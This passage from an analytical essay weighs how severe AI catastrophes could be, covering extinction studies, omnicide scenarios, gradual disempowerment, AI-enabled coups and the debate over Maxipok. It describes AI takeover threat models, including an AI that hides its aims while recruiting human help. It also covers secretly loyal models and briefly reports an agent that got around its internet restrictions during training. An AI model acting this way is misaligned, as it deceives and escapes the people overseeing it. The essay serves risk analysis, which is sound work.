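RAND's team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to the parts of the study quoted in The Sociable, RAND accepted this as an extinction threat but was unsure how AI would be instrumental in it. RAND could not rule out extinction through a pandemic.

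Vermeer concludes that to succeed in any of these ways, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after human society collapsed. He thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

A terrorist group or a government at war might meet the secrecy requirement, but it would have great difficulty surviving its own attack and then hunting down the last communities. An AI whose takeover attempt failed would by definition have lost control of the systems it needed. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that most of these disasters would stop short of extinction, at least for the three methods it considered.

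RAND's analysis is much weaker evidence about a successful takeover, as the Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply. An AI could first take control with few deaths, as in the Dutch example, and then cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked. The Observatory also criticises RAND for limiting a superintelligence to three methods that humans have already thought of. One reader answered that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that critics should name another method. That request is fair for a disaster caused by people but less fair for a superintelligence, because the critics' point is that humans may be unable to think of its method in advance.

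The study also leaves open what happens to the survivors later. A small population without modern industry would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and RAND says this could make the risk of extinction high even if the survivors could rebuild. That catastrophe could be natural. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened today. If survivors took a thousand years to rebuild and faced a 1% chance of dying out each century, about 10% of such collapses would end in extinction. The thousand years and the 1% are both guesses, and the 1% could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

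### How the scenarios for everyone dying end

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies "omnicides", events that kill all or almost all humans, by who caused them. It first separates intended from unintended killing, then divides the intended cases by whether the intention came from a state, another institution such as a company, individuals, or an AI. A case that could fit several of these categories goes into the first one in that order. Someone who meant to kill only part of the population counts as intending the killing, even if almost everyone died as a result.

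They illustrate each category with a story, and the endings differ more than the shared label suggests.

| Who intended the killing | What happens | Who is dead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines dominate the economy and take over farmland, and people starve | Most of the remaining humans |
| States | Automated defences respond to each other and start a global war | Almost everyone |
| A company | A robotics firm at war with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip | Most people |
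| Individuals | Groups that want humanity to end rehearse attacks in simulated worlds | Most or all people |
| AI | AI systems win a war, rule the survivors, and later use them as raw material | Everyone, it seems |

In the scenarios driven by humans, "most" or "almost all" people die, except in the one about people who want extinction, which leaves open whether anyone survives. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the scenarios to show that omnicide is possible, and did not estimate how likely any of them is. In the company scenario, much the same sequence of events could kill 3 billion people or 8 billion, depending on how well the vaccine and the quarantines worked. This makes the scenarios better evidence for a long tail of very severe disasters than for a separate peak at extinction.

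In the AI story, a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept the new rulers and people who don't. The survivors then lead pleasant lives under AI control until the machines no longer need them. Just after the war, the death toll would place this outcome in the middle of the severity distribution, but what happens later puts it at the far end.

### Do these disasters only come before one of the two ends?

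A defender of the extinction term could generalise from this story and argue that failed takeovers, pandemics and wars are temporary. On this view, humanity would either recover, with almost no long-run loss, or go on to die out or lose power to AI. A model should therefore count only the final outcome.

For a planner who discounts the future, the severity of a catastrophe that ends in extinction depends on how long the survivors last. Suppose half of humanity dies, and the rest survive for exactly a century before dying out. If immediate extinction has a severity of 1, this sequence has a severity of 0.57 at Jones's 2% discount rate and 0.95 at a rate of 0.1%. A slow recovery is also a loss to such a planner, as the earlier calculations showed, and the deaths are permanent even if the population recovers.

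The argument is stronger when the future matters equally at every date. Even then, an early disaster can change the chances of each ending. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a later takeover destroys everything of value, and consider a failed attempt that kills 5% of people first. With a severity of 0.025 for the deaths, the total expected loss rises from 20% to 22% if the attempt has no effect on the later risk. If it frightens governments into halving that risk, the total falls to about 12%. If it leaves them weaker and raises the risk to 30%, the total is about 32%. The effect on later risk is much larger than the loss from the 400 million deaths. (This is a reason to prepare a good response to a disaster, and no reason to want one.)

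The incidents of 2026 suggest that companies do react, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another of its agents got around its internet restrictions during training. A disaster that killed millions would surely get a much larger reaction, but governments might not respond to the right danger. If terrorists used AI to help create a pandemic, governments might restrict biological tools and do nothing about misaligned AI, or hand more of their security to AI systems because human officials had failed.

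The response could also do lasting harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that surveillance may be necessary to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI, and that governments may then extend it to other purposes. A state that watched everyone to prevent the next pandemic might never stop. In that future the population recovers and incomes grow, but people may have permanently lost much of their freedom, so the outcome is neither extinction nor a full recovery.

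## Losing control without mass death

People can lose power while staying alive, for example under a state that uses a disaster to justify constant surveillance. Gradual disempowerment requires neither a disaster nor an AI that plans to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and cooperation. A government that ruined its people would therefore ruin itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

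If AI did human work more cheaply, companies would replace workers. Wages would then make up less of all income, and people's spending would have less influence over what companies produce. Workers' savings could matter less too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) sets out when automation can pay for its own expansion without workers' savings.

Culture has also so far depended on people to produce and spread songs, news stories and ideologies. A belief that stopped a society from feeding itself tended to die out with its believers. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief however badly its followers fared.

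Kulveit and colleagues think each loss of human influence makes the others worse. Companies that employ few people can still pay for lobbying, and the laws they win can speed up automation. AI-produced media can persuade people that handing over decisions is sensible. Kulveit and colleagues would call an irreversible loss of influence an existential catastrophe.

### How a state stops needing its citizens

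The argument is clearest for a government funded mainly by taxes on wages. In a made-up example, suppose it taxes earnings at 30% and spends $10,000 on training someone, which raises that person's lifetime earnings by $50,000. The government gets back $15,000, more than it spent. If AI does most of the work and the same training raises earnings by only $10,000, the government gets back $3,000. Most of its income then comes from the owners of AI systems, and it can cut schools and hospitals without becoming poorer.

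AI would also reduce a government's need for consent. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers can strike, so even harsh governments have to keep enough people on their side. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove the risk of soldiers and police refusing orders, and automated factories would remove the risk of strikes. AI systems might also draft laws, advise politicians on which ones to pass, and explain them to the public. Citizens could still vote, but they would have little leverage over a government that ignored the result.

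The nearest existing comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income from a resource such as oil. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil has paid for fairly comfortable lives, but citizens have very little say in how they are governed. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on them, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

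Norway is also rich in oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. The token tax paper similarly proposes that governments pass taxes on AI use now, before they lose the incentive to do so. But every oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and workers (many of them foreign), so the comparison tests only the part of the argument about taxes.

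### When a few people keep the power

A small group, or even one person, who no longer needs others' cooperation could also use AI to take power on purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how in *AI-enabled coups*. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to try, and that it could happen in established democracies.

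They identify three things that would make a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one person.** AI systems could replace the soldiers and civil servants on whom even dictators rely, and developers could make those systems obey a single leader.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. If the armed forces then adopted the model, the loyalty would come with it.
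- **Exclusive access.** A few officials could keep for themselves an AI that was better than any human at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes. The group could turn an existing army against the government, build an AI-controlled force of its own, or win an election and then dismantle the checks on its power. An elected leader who took the last route might kill very few people and leave most incomes unchanged.

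Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside bodies, and that governments buy critical AI systems from more than one supplier. These measures would help more against a secret plot than against a gradual loss of influence that no one planned.

### What people would be left with

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of power shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. These two kinds of disempowerment and the coup scenarios cover a wide range of outcomes.

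| Ending | Deaths | Living standards | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives comfortably, but AI systems make the important decisions | none | unharmed, perhaps much higher | almost entirely lost |
| A small group rules a prosperous population | few, mostly in the seizure of power | little damage | lost by nearly everyone, kept by the rulers |
| People depend on payments that barely cover food and shelter | some, from hunger and untreated illness | severe damage | mostly lost |
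| A government represses people it no longer needs | some, from violence | incomes may hold up, but safety and freedom do not | lost by nearly everyone |
| Humanity slowly dies out | everyone in the end | from no damage to severe | lost |

The first two rows are the most awkward for a model that counts only deaths or consumption.

Slow extinction might also not show up in a death count for a long time. Critch and Tsimerman describe a violent version, in which machines take over the farmland, but low birth rates alone could cause extinction without anyone dying early. If each generation were half the size of the one before and generations were 30 years apart, today's 8.2 billion people would have about 8 million descendants after 300 years and under 5,000 after about 620. Greenblatt's definition of extinction after a takeover has a 300-year limit, so it would exclude this case.

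### Owners, voters and assistants

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, doubts that everyone would lose power unless AI systems were misaligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if people's work becomes worthless, the income goes to the people who own the machines. Even if AIs earned wages, developers could make more copies so cheaply that competition would drive those wages down, and governments could tax whatever remained. He expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, but he guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

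Kulveit replied that property rights hold only while the state enforces them, so people who lived on investments would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state completely. The answer was that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn wages, whereas someone with no other income might starve. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a harsher possibility, in which AI systems competing with people for energy, land and minerals ignore human property rights and set people's incomes at whatever level they like, possibly zero. Its survey of redistribution policies assumes that this does not happen. A tax on AI is therefore a good defence against an economy that neglects people only while AI systems obey the law.

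Voters might protect people who own nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company through which AI agents would operate. To the objection that such companies might come to control much of the economy, it replies that humans would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This depends on who else can vote. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots become legal persons and gain the vote, and humans can then be outvoted even if they all vote together. Keeping the vote for humans would prevent that, and seems fairly easy to do early on.

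A harder problem is whether formal power would still mean anything. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name although the King no longer decides how to spend it. One reader objected that British kings did not lose power without noticing. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and the monarchs who followed gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. This is a good objection because it suggests that rulers notice when they are losing power and usually fight. Yet the fighting only slowed the change, and the royal family kept its palaces. If humans ended up like the British monarchy, they would be rich and safe, but their role would be largely ceremonial.

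Davidson also expects aligned AI to warn people. If everyone had a truthful and very capable assistant, voters and presidents would both know that they were about to lose control. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* grants that personal assistants would help a little, but points out that companies and states pursue goals of their own. For the sake of argument, it gives individuals 60% of the world's agency, and companies and states 20% each. If AI then made individuals three times as effective, and companies and states ten times, the individuals' share would fall to 31%, even if every assistant were perfectly loyal to its owner.

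The claim that organisations would gain more than individuals is a guess, and people run organisations. Davidson asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let their own institutions escape their control. Kulveit thinks the nominal head of a large organisation often serves it more than they direct it. Even if Davidson is right and a small elite keeps control, everyone else may still lose it.

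They disagree in a similar way about the cultural argument. Kulveit notes that people in India and Pakistan with almost no money influence American right-wing debate through anonymous accounts. AI systems could likewise shape what people want without owning anything. The reader who brought up the kings thinks a little money might be enough to resist this. If groups on the side of humans paid for 1% of AI-made content, it might be nearly as engaging as the rest, and people would then choose whichever message they preferred. That seems plausible for entertainment, but it is less reassuring for beliefs that people cannot easily check.

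### Would people notice in time?

Since the process is gradual, Davidson thinks people could study it as it happened and respond far better than they could today. Jedlička (2026) makes a related objection from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out strikes, protests, political parties and wars. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens now include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The European Union might cushion job losses more than the United States would, and China's government can control both the technology and public discussion of it.

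Jedlička does not conclude that people will be safe. He notes that the machine-breaking had mostly short-lived effects, and that a government that crushes a revolt may be stronger for decades afterwards. He also warns against *survivorship bias*, the mistake of trusting a record that contains only successes. Societies have often escaped traps created by technology, but none has faced a more intelligent rival.

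Others doubt that institutions could still correct themselves. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions can lose the capacity to change course, after which recovery is no longer feasible. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, adds that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions are healthy enough to notice the problem. A public that already struggles to agree on basic facts may not notice it. Neither argument shows how quickly institutions would lose the capacity to correct themselves, which Davidson's hope depends on.

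A slow decline also gives each leader an excuse to wait. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines someone accepting a deal that gives them wealth and power for the next hundred years and then lets their AI do as it pleases. If enough people took such deals, those who refused would fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there might be no obviously fair way to divide them.

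### A resting place or a slow road

Partial disempowerment is an outcome between extinction and no catastrophe only if it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a society that has handed many decisions to AI could still be between the two extremes, with some influence left and some chance of regaining the rest.

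The claim that losses reinforce one another is bad news for the middle. Davidson asks why the same feedback would not keep things good, given that they start out good. If influence over the economy helps people to keep influence over the state, and the reverse, then people who still have plenty should gain more, and people who have too little should lose the rest. A simple equation captures this. Let h be people's share of influence, from 0 to 1, and let h* be the threshold between the two cases:

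dh/dt = k·h·(1 − h)·(h − h*).

Above h*, the share rises towards 1, and below it the share falls towards 0. Between 0 and 1, the share can stay constant only at h*, and any small disturbance moves it away. So the more convincing Kulveit and colleagues' argument is, the more it supports a two-peaked forecast, at least when severity measures control.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its direction. With h* = 0.5 and k = 0.1 a year, the distance from the threshold at first doubles about every 28 years, and a society that starts at 45% takes about a century to reach 10%. At Jones's 2% discount rate, most of the future's value falls within that century, so his planner would care mainly about the slow decline itself. At a 0.1% discount rate, the first century contains only 9.5% of the value, and nearly all the rest depends on where the decline ends.

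Resistance of the kind that Jedlička describes could stop a loss of control partway. If every loss of influence provoked a stronger political reaction, humanity's share of influence might settle at 60% or 30% instead of moving to 0% or 100%. Resistance would probably be weaker if people were comfortable than if they were poor, since hungry people have more reason to revolt. Davidson makes much the same point when he tries to build the best case for gradual disempowerment. In his scenario, AI systems give people a good life but take more than 99% of all resources for purposes that nobody values, and people have little selfish reason to stop them.

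Keeping everyone comfortable would also become cheap. Giving 8.2 billion people $40,000 a year each, Jones's figure for American consumption, would take about $330 trillion, roughly three times the world's current output. If the economy grew by 10% a year, it would be a hundred times larger in about half a century, and the same payments would take 3% of it. A state or an AI that wanted to keep people comfortable could easily afford to, so competition alone is unlikely to force it to stop. As with the survivors of a sudden takeover, people's fate would depend on whether those in power kept wanting this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans are unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. He could be right even if the payments were affordable, because people with no influence could do nothing if those in power changed their minds.

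Davidson has a separate reason to expect the middle to be short. Gradual disempowerment without a takeover requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. He thinks that millions of very fast AI researchers, working for years, would either make AI much better aligned or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which he calls "two basins of attraction". He allows one exception, in which companies know how to build truthful AI but sell a flattering kind because customers prefer it. This exception deserves more weight than he gives it, because many companies already choose what sells over what is good for their customers.

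Rule by a small group may last longest, because AI would remove several of the ways dictatorships end. Soldiers could not change sides, officials could not quietly stop cooperating, and a regime that used AI to enforce its rules might keep its founders' values in place for a very long time. However, a reader of the LessWrong summary of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it completely and cannot easily use people to control it, so misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. The group's rule would last only as long as its AI stayed loyal, and if it did not, no one else would have the means to intervene.

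## Whether the long-run future is worth nearly everything or nearly nothing

A dictatorship that kept everyone comfortable forever would score low on a severity scale based on deaths or lost income. Some philosophers instead measure severity as the share of long-run value lost, compared with the best future humanity could have had. On this scale, the two-peak claim is that almost every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless.

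The claim grew out of the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that very advanced technology could support enormous numbers of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a great many good lives. He concluded that utilitarians should nevertheless care more about safety than speed. As a rough illustration, if the good future lasted a billion years and every year were worth the same, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its value. A 1% risk of never reaching that future would lose as much expected value as a delay of ten million years.

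Bostrom later offered a rule of thumb called *Maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Besides extinction, existential catastrophes include a permanent worldwide totalitarian state and an AI that takes all power but keeps some humans alive.

Bostrom also wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if many plausible scenarios lie at every point between them.

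In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) turn that condition into a precise claim called *Dichotomy* and argue that it is probably false. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe has a probability distribution with one strong peak near zero, another at some high value, and very little in between, no matter what anyone does. This is a strong claim, because it means that nobody could move the future to a point between the peaks even by trying.

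Maxipok follows from Dichotomy with two more assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi accept. The first is that people can change the probability of catastrophe, and the second is that differences within a peak are tiny compared with the distance between the peaks. The action that does the most good in the long run then does nearly all of that good by making catastrophe less likely.

### Saving the world and making it worse

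To test this, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they could have used. P is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K is the expected value of the future if none does. The gain from the action is

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making a future without catastrophe better or worse.

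Their main example is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If a future without either problem is worth 100, the numbers are:

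| | Chance of survival (P) | Value if humanity survives (K) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

The world government's existential impact is +1 and its trajectory impact is −5, so it makes things worse by 4. It is still the right choice under Maxipok, because only existential impact counts under that principle.

The verdict depends on the assumption that the world government would lower future value by 5%. If the loss were less than 1%, the world government would be worth having. If it were 95%, the world government would itself be an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok would correctly rule it out. Maxipok goes wrong for losses that are large enough to matter but too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

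The split measures value relative to a catastrophe, so it treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. If someone found a way to make AI takeovers less deadly but no less likely, P and K would both stay the same. The discovery would have no value under the formula, although it might save billions of lives.

### Would good societies end up in the same place?

Bostrom himself expected two peaks because many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes or is pulled in by gravity. Similarly, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

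One reply uses the case of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. If moral knowledge always changed people's motives, the dictator could avoid hearing the arguments. Competition wouldn't force the dictator to improve either, because there would be no rivals. The resulting society could be anything from terrible to excellent, depending on the dictator's preferences.

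Wealth might make people more generous, however, because their selfish wants may run out while their wish to do good does not. Suppose a person's utility is log x + y/1,000,000, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on good causes, both in multiples of today's average income. This person is extremely selfish by ordinary standards and spends the first million on themselves. But with a billion to spend, they would give away 99.9% of it. If future people are rich enough, even a faint concern for others could determine what happens to most of the universe.

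MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish wants can never be fully satisfied. People might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as they can. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they are, but if many people want this, they could compete without limit. Moral spending could also go to the wrong things, such as endless temples to a favoured god.

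One reader of the paper suggested that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right would pool their evidence and come to agree. That would produce a peak somewhere, but only among people with this motive. Someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows may agree about every fact and still want different things. The argument for convergence seems weak unless nearly everyone with power wants to do what is right, whatever that is. Even if humans avoided gradual disempowerment and kept all their influence, they could still use it badly.

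### Is there a ceiling on how good the future can be?

If value has an upper limit that is easy to approach, most futures in which humanity survives might be close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion very happy people who are free, at peace and living on an unspoiled Earth. Almost nobody would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests most people think this modest utopia has a good part of the value of the best possible future.

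A limit on value supports two peaks only if it falls in a fairly narrow range. Suppose value equals W/(W + S), where W is the number of good lives ever lived and S is the number at which value reaches half its limit, and suppose 100 billion good lives have been lived so far. If S is a billion, humanity has already reached 99% of the limit and survival adds almost nothing. If S is 10 trillion, past lives account for 1% of the limit and a future with a quadrillion lives brings the total to 99%. But a future with 10 trillion lives brings it to only about half, so some futures have intermediate value even when the limit is in the right range.

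It also matters whether the limit on value applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, or only to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve looks almost straight over a very short stretch, so people should act as if value had no limit. Applying the limit only to humanity's difference avoids this problem, but MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, think such views have serious problems of their own.

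The hardest problem concerns very bad futures, because badness does not appear to have a limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, however large it was to begin with. The value of some futures would then be far below zero, across a huge range. Jones's utility function for a single person also has an upper limit but no lower limit when γ is above 1. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that there are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a modest utopia is near the upper limit of value, a universe devoted entirely to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. A one in 10²² chance of such a universe would be enough to make humanity's survival bad on average, which conflicts with Maxipok, since that principle does not favour extinction.

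This last step is less damaging than it looks. Many people accept a limit on value because they don't want tiny chances of enormous outcomes to control their decisions, so they would probably also refuse to let a one-in-10²² chance of hell control them. A reader of the paper also doubted that future beings would go on living in large numbers if their lives were worse than death, unless someone kept them alive as a threat. The spread of negative futures is a problem for Dichotomy, but it doesn't show that someone who thinks value is limited has to welcome extinction.

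### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true if a few uses of matter and energy were vastly better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. They ask whether the ordinary good uses that people are likely to choose would produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the best ones. If so, a civilisation that made valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other civilisation's future would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

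How much the long-run future is likely to be worth depends on what future people are likely to do. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless isn't enough to settle the question. Almost no way of arranging metal produces a working car, but General Motors produces cars because it is trying to.

There is little evidence about how intense the best experiences can be. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, people's sense of light, sound and weight rises with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly, which would make extremely intense pleasure rarer.

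A choice between two lives tests the intuition more directly. One offers ten years as good as the best experiences a person has ever had. The other offers three days of the best experience possible for any being, then feeling neither good nor bad for the rest of the ten years. Three days are about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times better than the best human one should choose the second life. MacAskill and Assadi find the first life better or the choice unclear. They add that human feelings evolved for survival, so other minds might be capable of much greater joy, and remain agnostic.

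If the best uses are this much better, the result does not support using a growth model with an extinction term. A rich, free and peaceful Earth that made no valorium would sit in the low peak, alongside extinction, though Jones's planner would count it as a complete success. The distribution of long-run value could have two sharp peaks, with most of the probability at the low one, even if there were no chance of catastrophe.

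Something similar happens if a good future depends on getting several moral questions right. MacAskill and finm suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as how large the population should be and how to treat digital minds. A society that got one of them badly wrong could lose most of the value it could have achieved. Suppose a surviving society faces five such questions, has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, and loses 90% of the remaining value with each mistake. It then has a 3% chance of the best future, a 16% chance of a tenth of the best value, and an 81% chance of a hundredth or less.

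### Divided resources and uncertain theories

MacAskill and Assadi think two problems would remain even if one of the three arguments were right about value. The first is that different groups might control different parts of the future. If groups that make valorium controlled 30% of space and the others made nothing of value, the future would be worth 30% as much as the best possible one. The future could also have an intermediate value if individuals spent part of their wealth well and part of it badly.

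A reader replied that having very many groups would make the outcome *more* predictable. Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of using its resources in the best way. With three equal groups, the share of resources put to the best use has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so the outcome could vary widely. With 10,000 equal groups, the standard deviation is under half a point, and nearly every future in which humanity survives would be worth about 30% of the best one. The distribution of value would then have two sharp peaks again, at zero and at 30%.

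The reply is right about the shape of the distribution, but Maxipok still doesn't follow. All the groups would come from Earth, so better values at the time of settlement could raise every group's chance of a good outcome, say from 30% to 33%. That would increase the value of surviving futures by a tenth without preventing any catastrophe.

The other problem is that nobody knows whether any of these theories is true. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a theory on which every future is worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance to one on which the values of futures are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Their combined forecast puts 40% of the probability between 10 and 90, so it doesn't have two peaks with little in between.

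MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick, because more might be at stake if Dichotomy is true. If the best futures on the two-peaked theory were worth a thousand times more than the best on the other theory, the two-peaked theory would dominate any calculation of expected value. They reply first that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories, and some natural methods give the best future the same value on each. Their second reply is that the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme theories. If the best uses of resources might be a thousand times better than the others, they might be a hundred thousand times better, and people can hardly be a hundred times more confident in the first figure than in the second. Each more extreme theory then counts for more than the last, and the total grows without limit.

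Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, made a more practical version of the argument about stakes in response to MacAskill and finm. If the future depends on many fragile factors, even a tenfold improvement might only raise its value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. Far more is at stake in worlds where people would get things right unless some disaster stopped them. On this view, it makes sense to act as if the distribution of the future's value had two peaks, one near the best possible and one near zero, even if it probably doesn't.

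MacAskill replied that a hundred fragile factors would make improvement nearly hopeless, but with five, people might fix the one that society was getting wrong. He partly agrees that worlds where people converge on good values matter more. This seems the best surviving reason for Maxipok, but it concerns where to direct effort and doesn't show that a forecast of the long-run future should have two peaks.

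### How long would a loss have to last?

Maxipok might also be right because nothing short of extinction has lasting effects. In that case, the effects of world wars and dictatorships would all eventually fade. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, counts a change as a trajectory change only if it is extremely long-lasting, and excludes events that would have happened a little later anyway.

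MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support only avoiding extinction, not Maxipok. It would even weaken the case for work on AI alignment, since a civilisation of AIs that had killed their makers would still come from Earth. But they expect some effects to last through *lock-in*, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but give no figure for either.

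They describe two ways it could happen. An AI enforcing a constitution could copy itself, keep backups in many places, and check its current goals against its original ones. Space settlement could also lock in the balance of power, if the distances between stars make a settled system much easier to defend than to attack. Earlier events could decide who benefits. A dictator who expected to stay in power for ten years might use them to find a way to stay for 20 more, and advanced AI might arrive within that time.

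Readers of the paper doubted that the first mechanism would last forever. An AI with fixed goals would keep learning about the world, and what it learned could change how it understood the words in its constitution. An occasional random choice could also let a society escape the lock-in. These objections matter because the world-government example depends on an extraordinarily long lock-in. In a billion-year future in which every year counts equally, a 5% loss has to last for 200 million years to be as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. The same loss over 10,000 years would be only one part in two million of the total value.

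### A weaker claim about lock-in

Some critics think MacAskill and Assadi chose too strong a version of Maxipok. Bostrom presented it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. Governments that disagree about nearly everything might still agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

One of these critics proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that make the long-run future predictably worse would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would have had without any lock-in. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. The critic accepts exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a good civilisation and a useless one.

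A hypothetical forecast shows how far this would justify a single-term model. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a harmful lock-in, and that nine in ten lock-ins leave 5% of the future's value while the rest leave half.

| What the model counts | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Every outcome at its own severity | 18.6% |
| A single term for extinction and all harmful lock-ins | 20% |
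| A single term for extinction only | 5% |

A single term is therefore nearly enough if it covers both extinction and lock-ins, but a term for extinction alone misses almost three quarters of the loss. The result also depends on what share of lock-ins are nearly total losses. If only six in ten were, the true figure would be 16.6%, and a single term of 20% would be too high by about a fifth.

The weaker claim has no more evidence than the strong one. The immortal dictator is a problem for both, since a dictator with mixed values could leave a future worth 40% of the best. The weaker claim is more plausible if great futures are hard to reach. *Beyond Maxipok*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a great outcome almost certainly requires a good process of collective reflection, so avoiding catastrophe is necessary but not sufficient. If so, any lock-in that prevented such reflection could lose most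 of the future's value. But a society that never started reflecting would also lose it, without any event that a model could represent as a catastrophe.

### A planner who discounts the future

Bostrom's argument matters much less to the planner in a growth model, whose 2% discount rate puts almost no weight on the distant settlements that dominate the argument.

For the world-government example, the table shows how long a 5% loss of value must last to be as bad as an immediate 1% chance of extinction, if every year would otherwise have the same value.

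| Discount rate | How long the 5% loss must last |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 11 years |
| 0.1% a year | 223 years |
| None, in a billion-year future | 200 million years |

Jones's planner would reject the world government if its costs lasted even a little over a decade, whether or not anything could be locked in for ever. Philosophers who treat all times equally have to work out whether permanent lock-in is possible before they can decide.

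The two approaches also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. The takeover in which nobody dies and incomes stay at today's American average is a 12% loss to Jones's planner, but it could be a loss of close to 100% to someone who cares about the whole long-run future. So even if Dichotomy were true, the probability of the low peak would be the wrong value for δ.

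## What surveys and forecasts say about the shape

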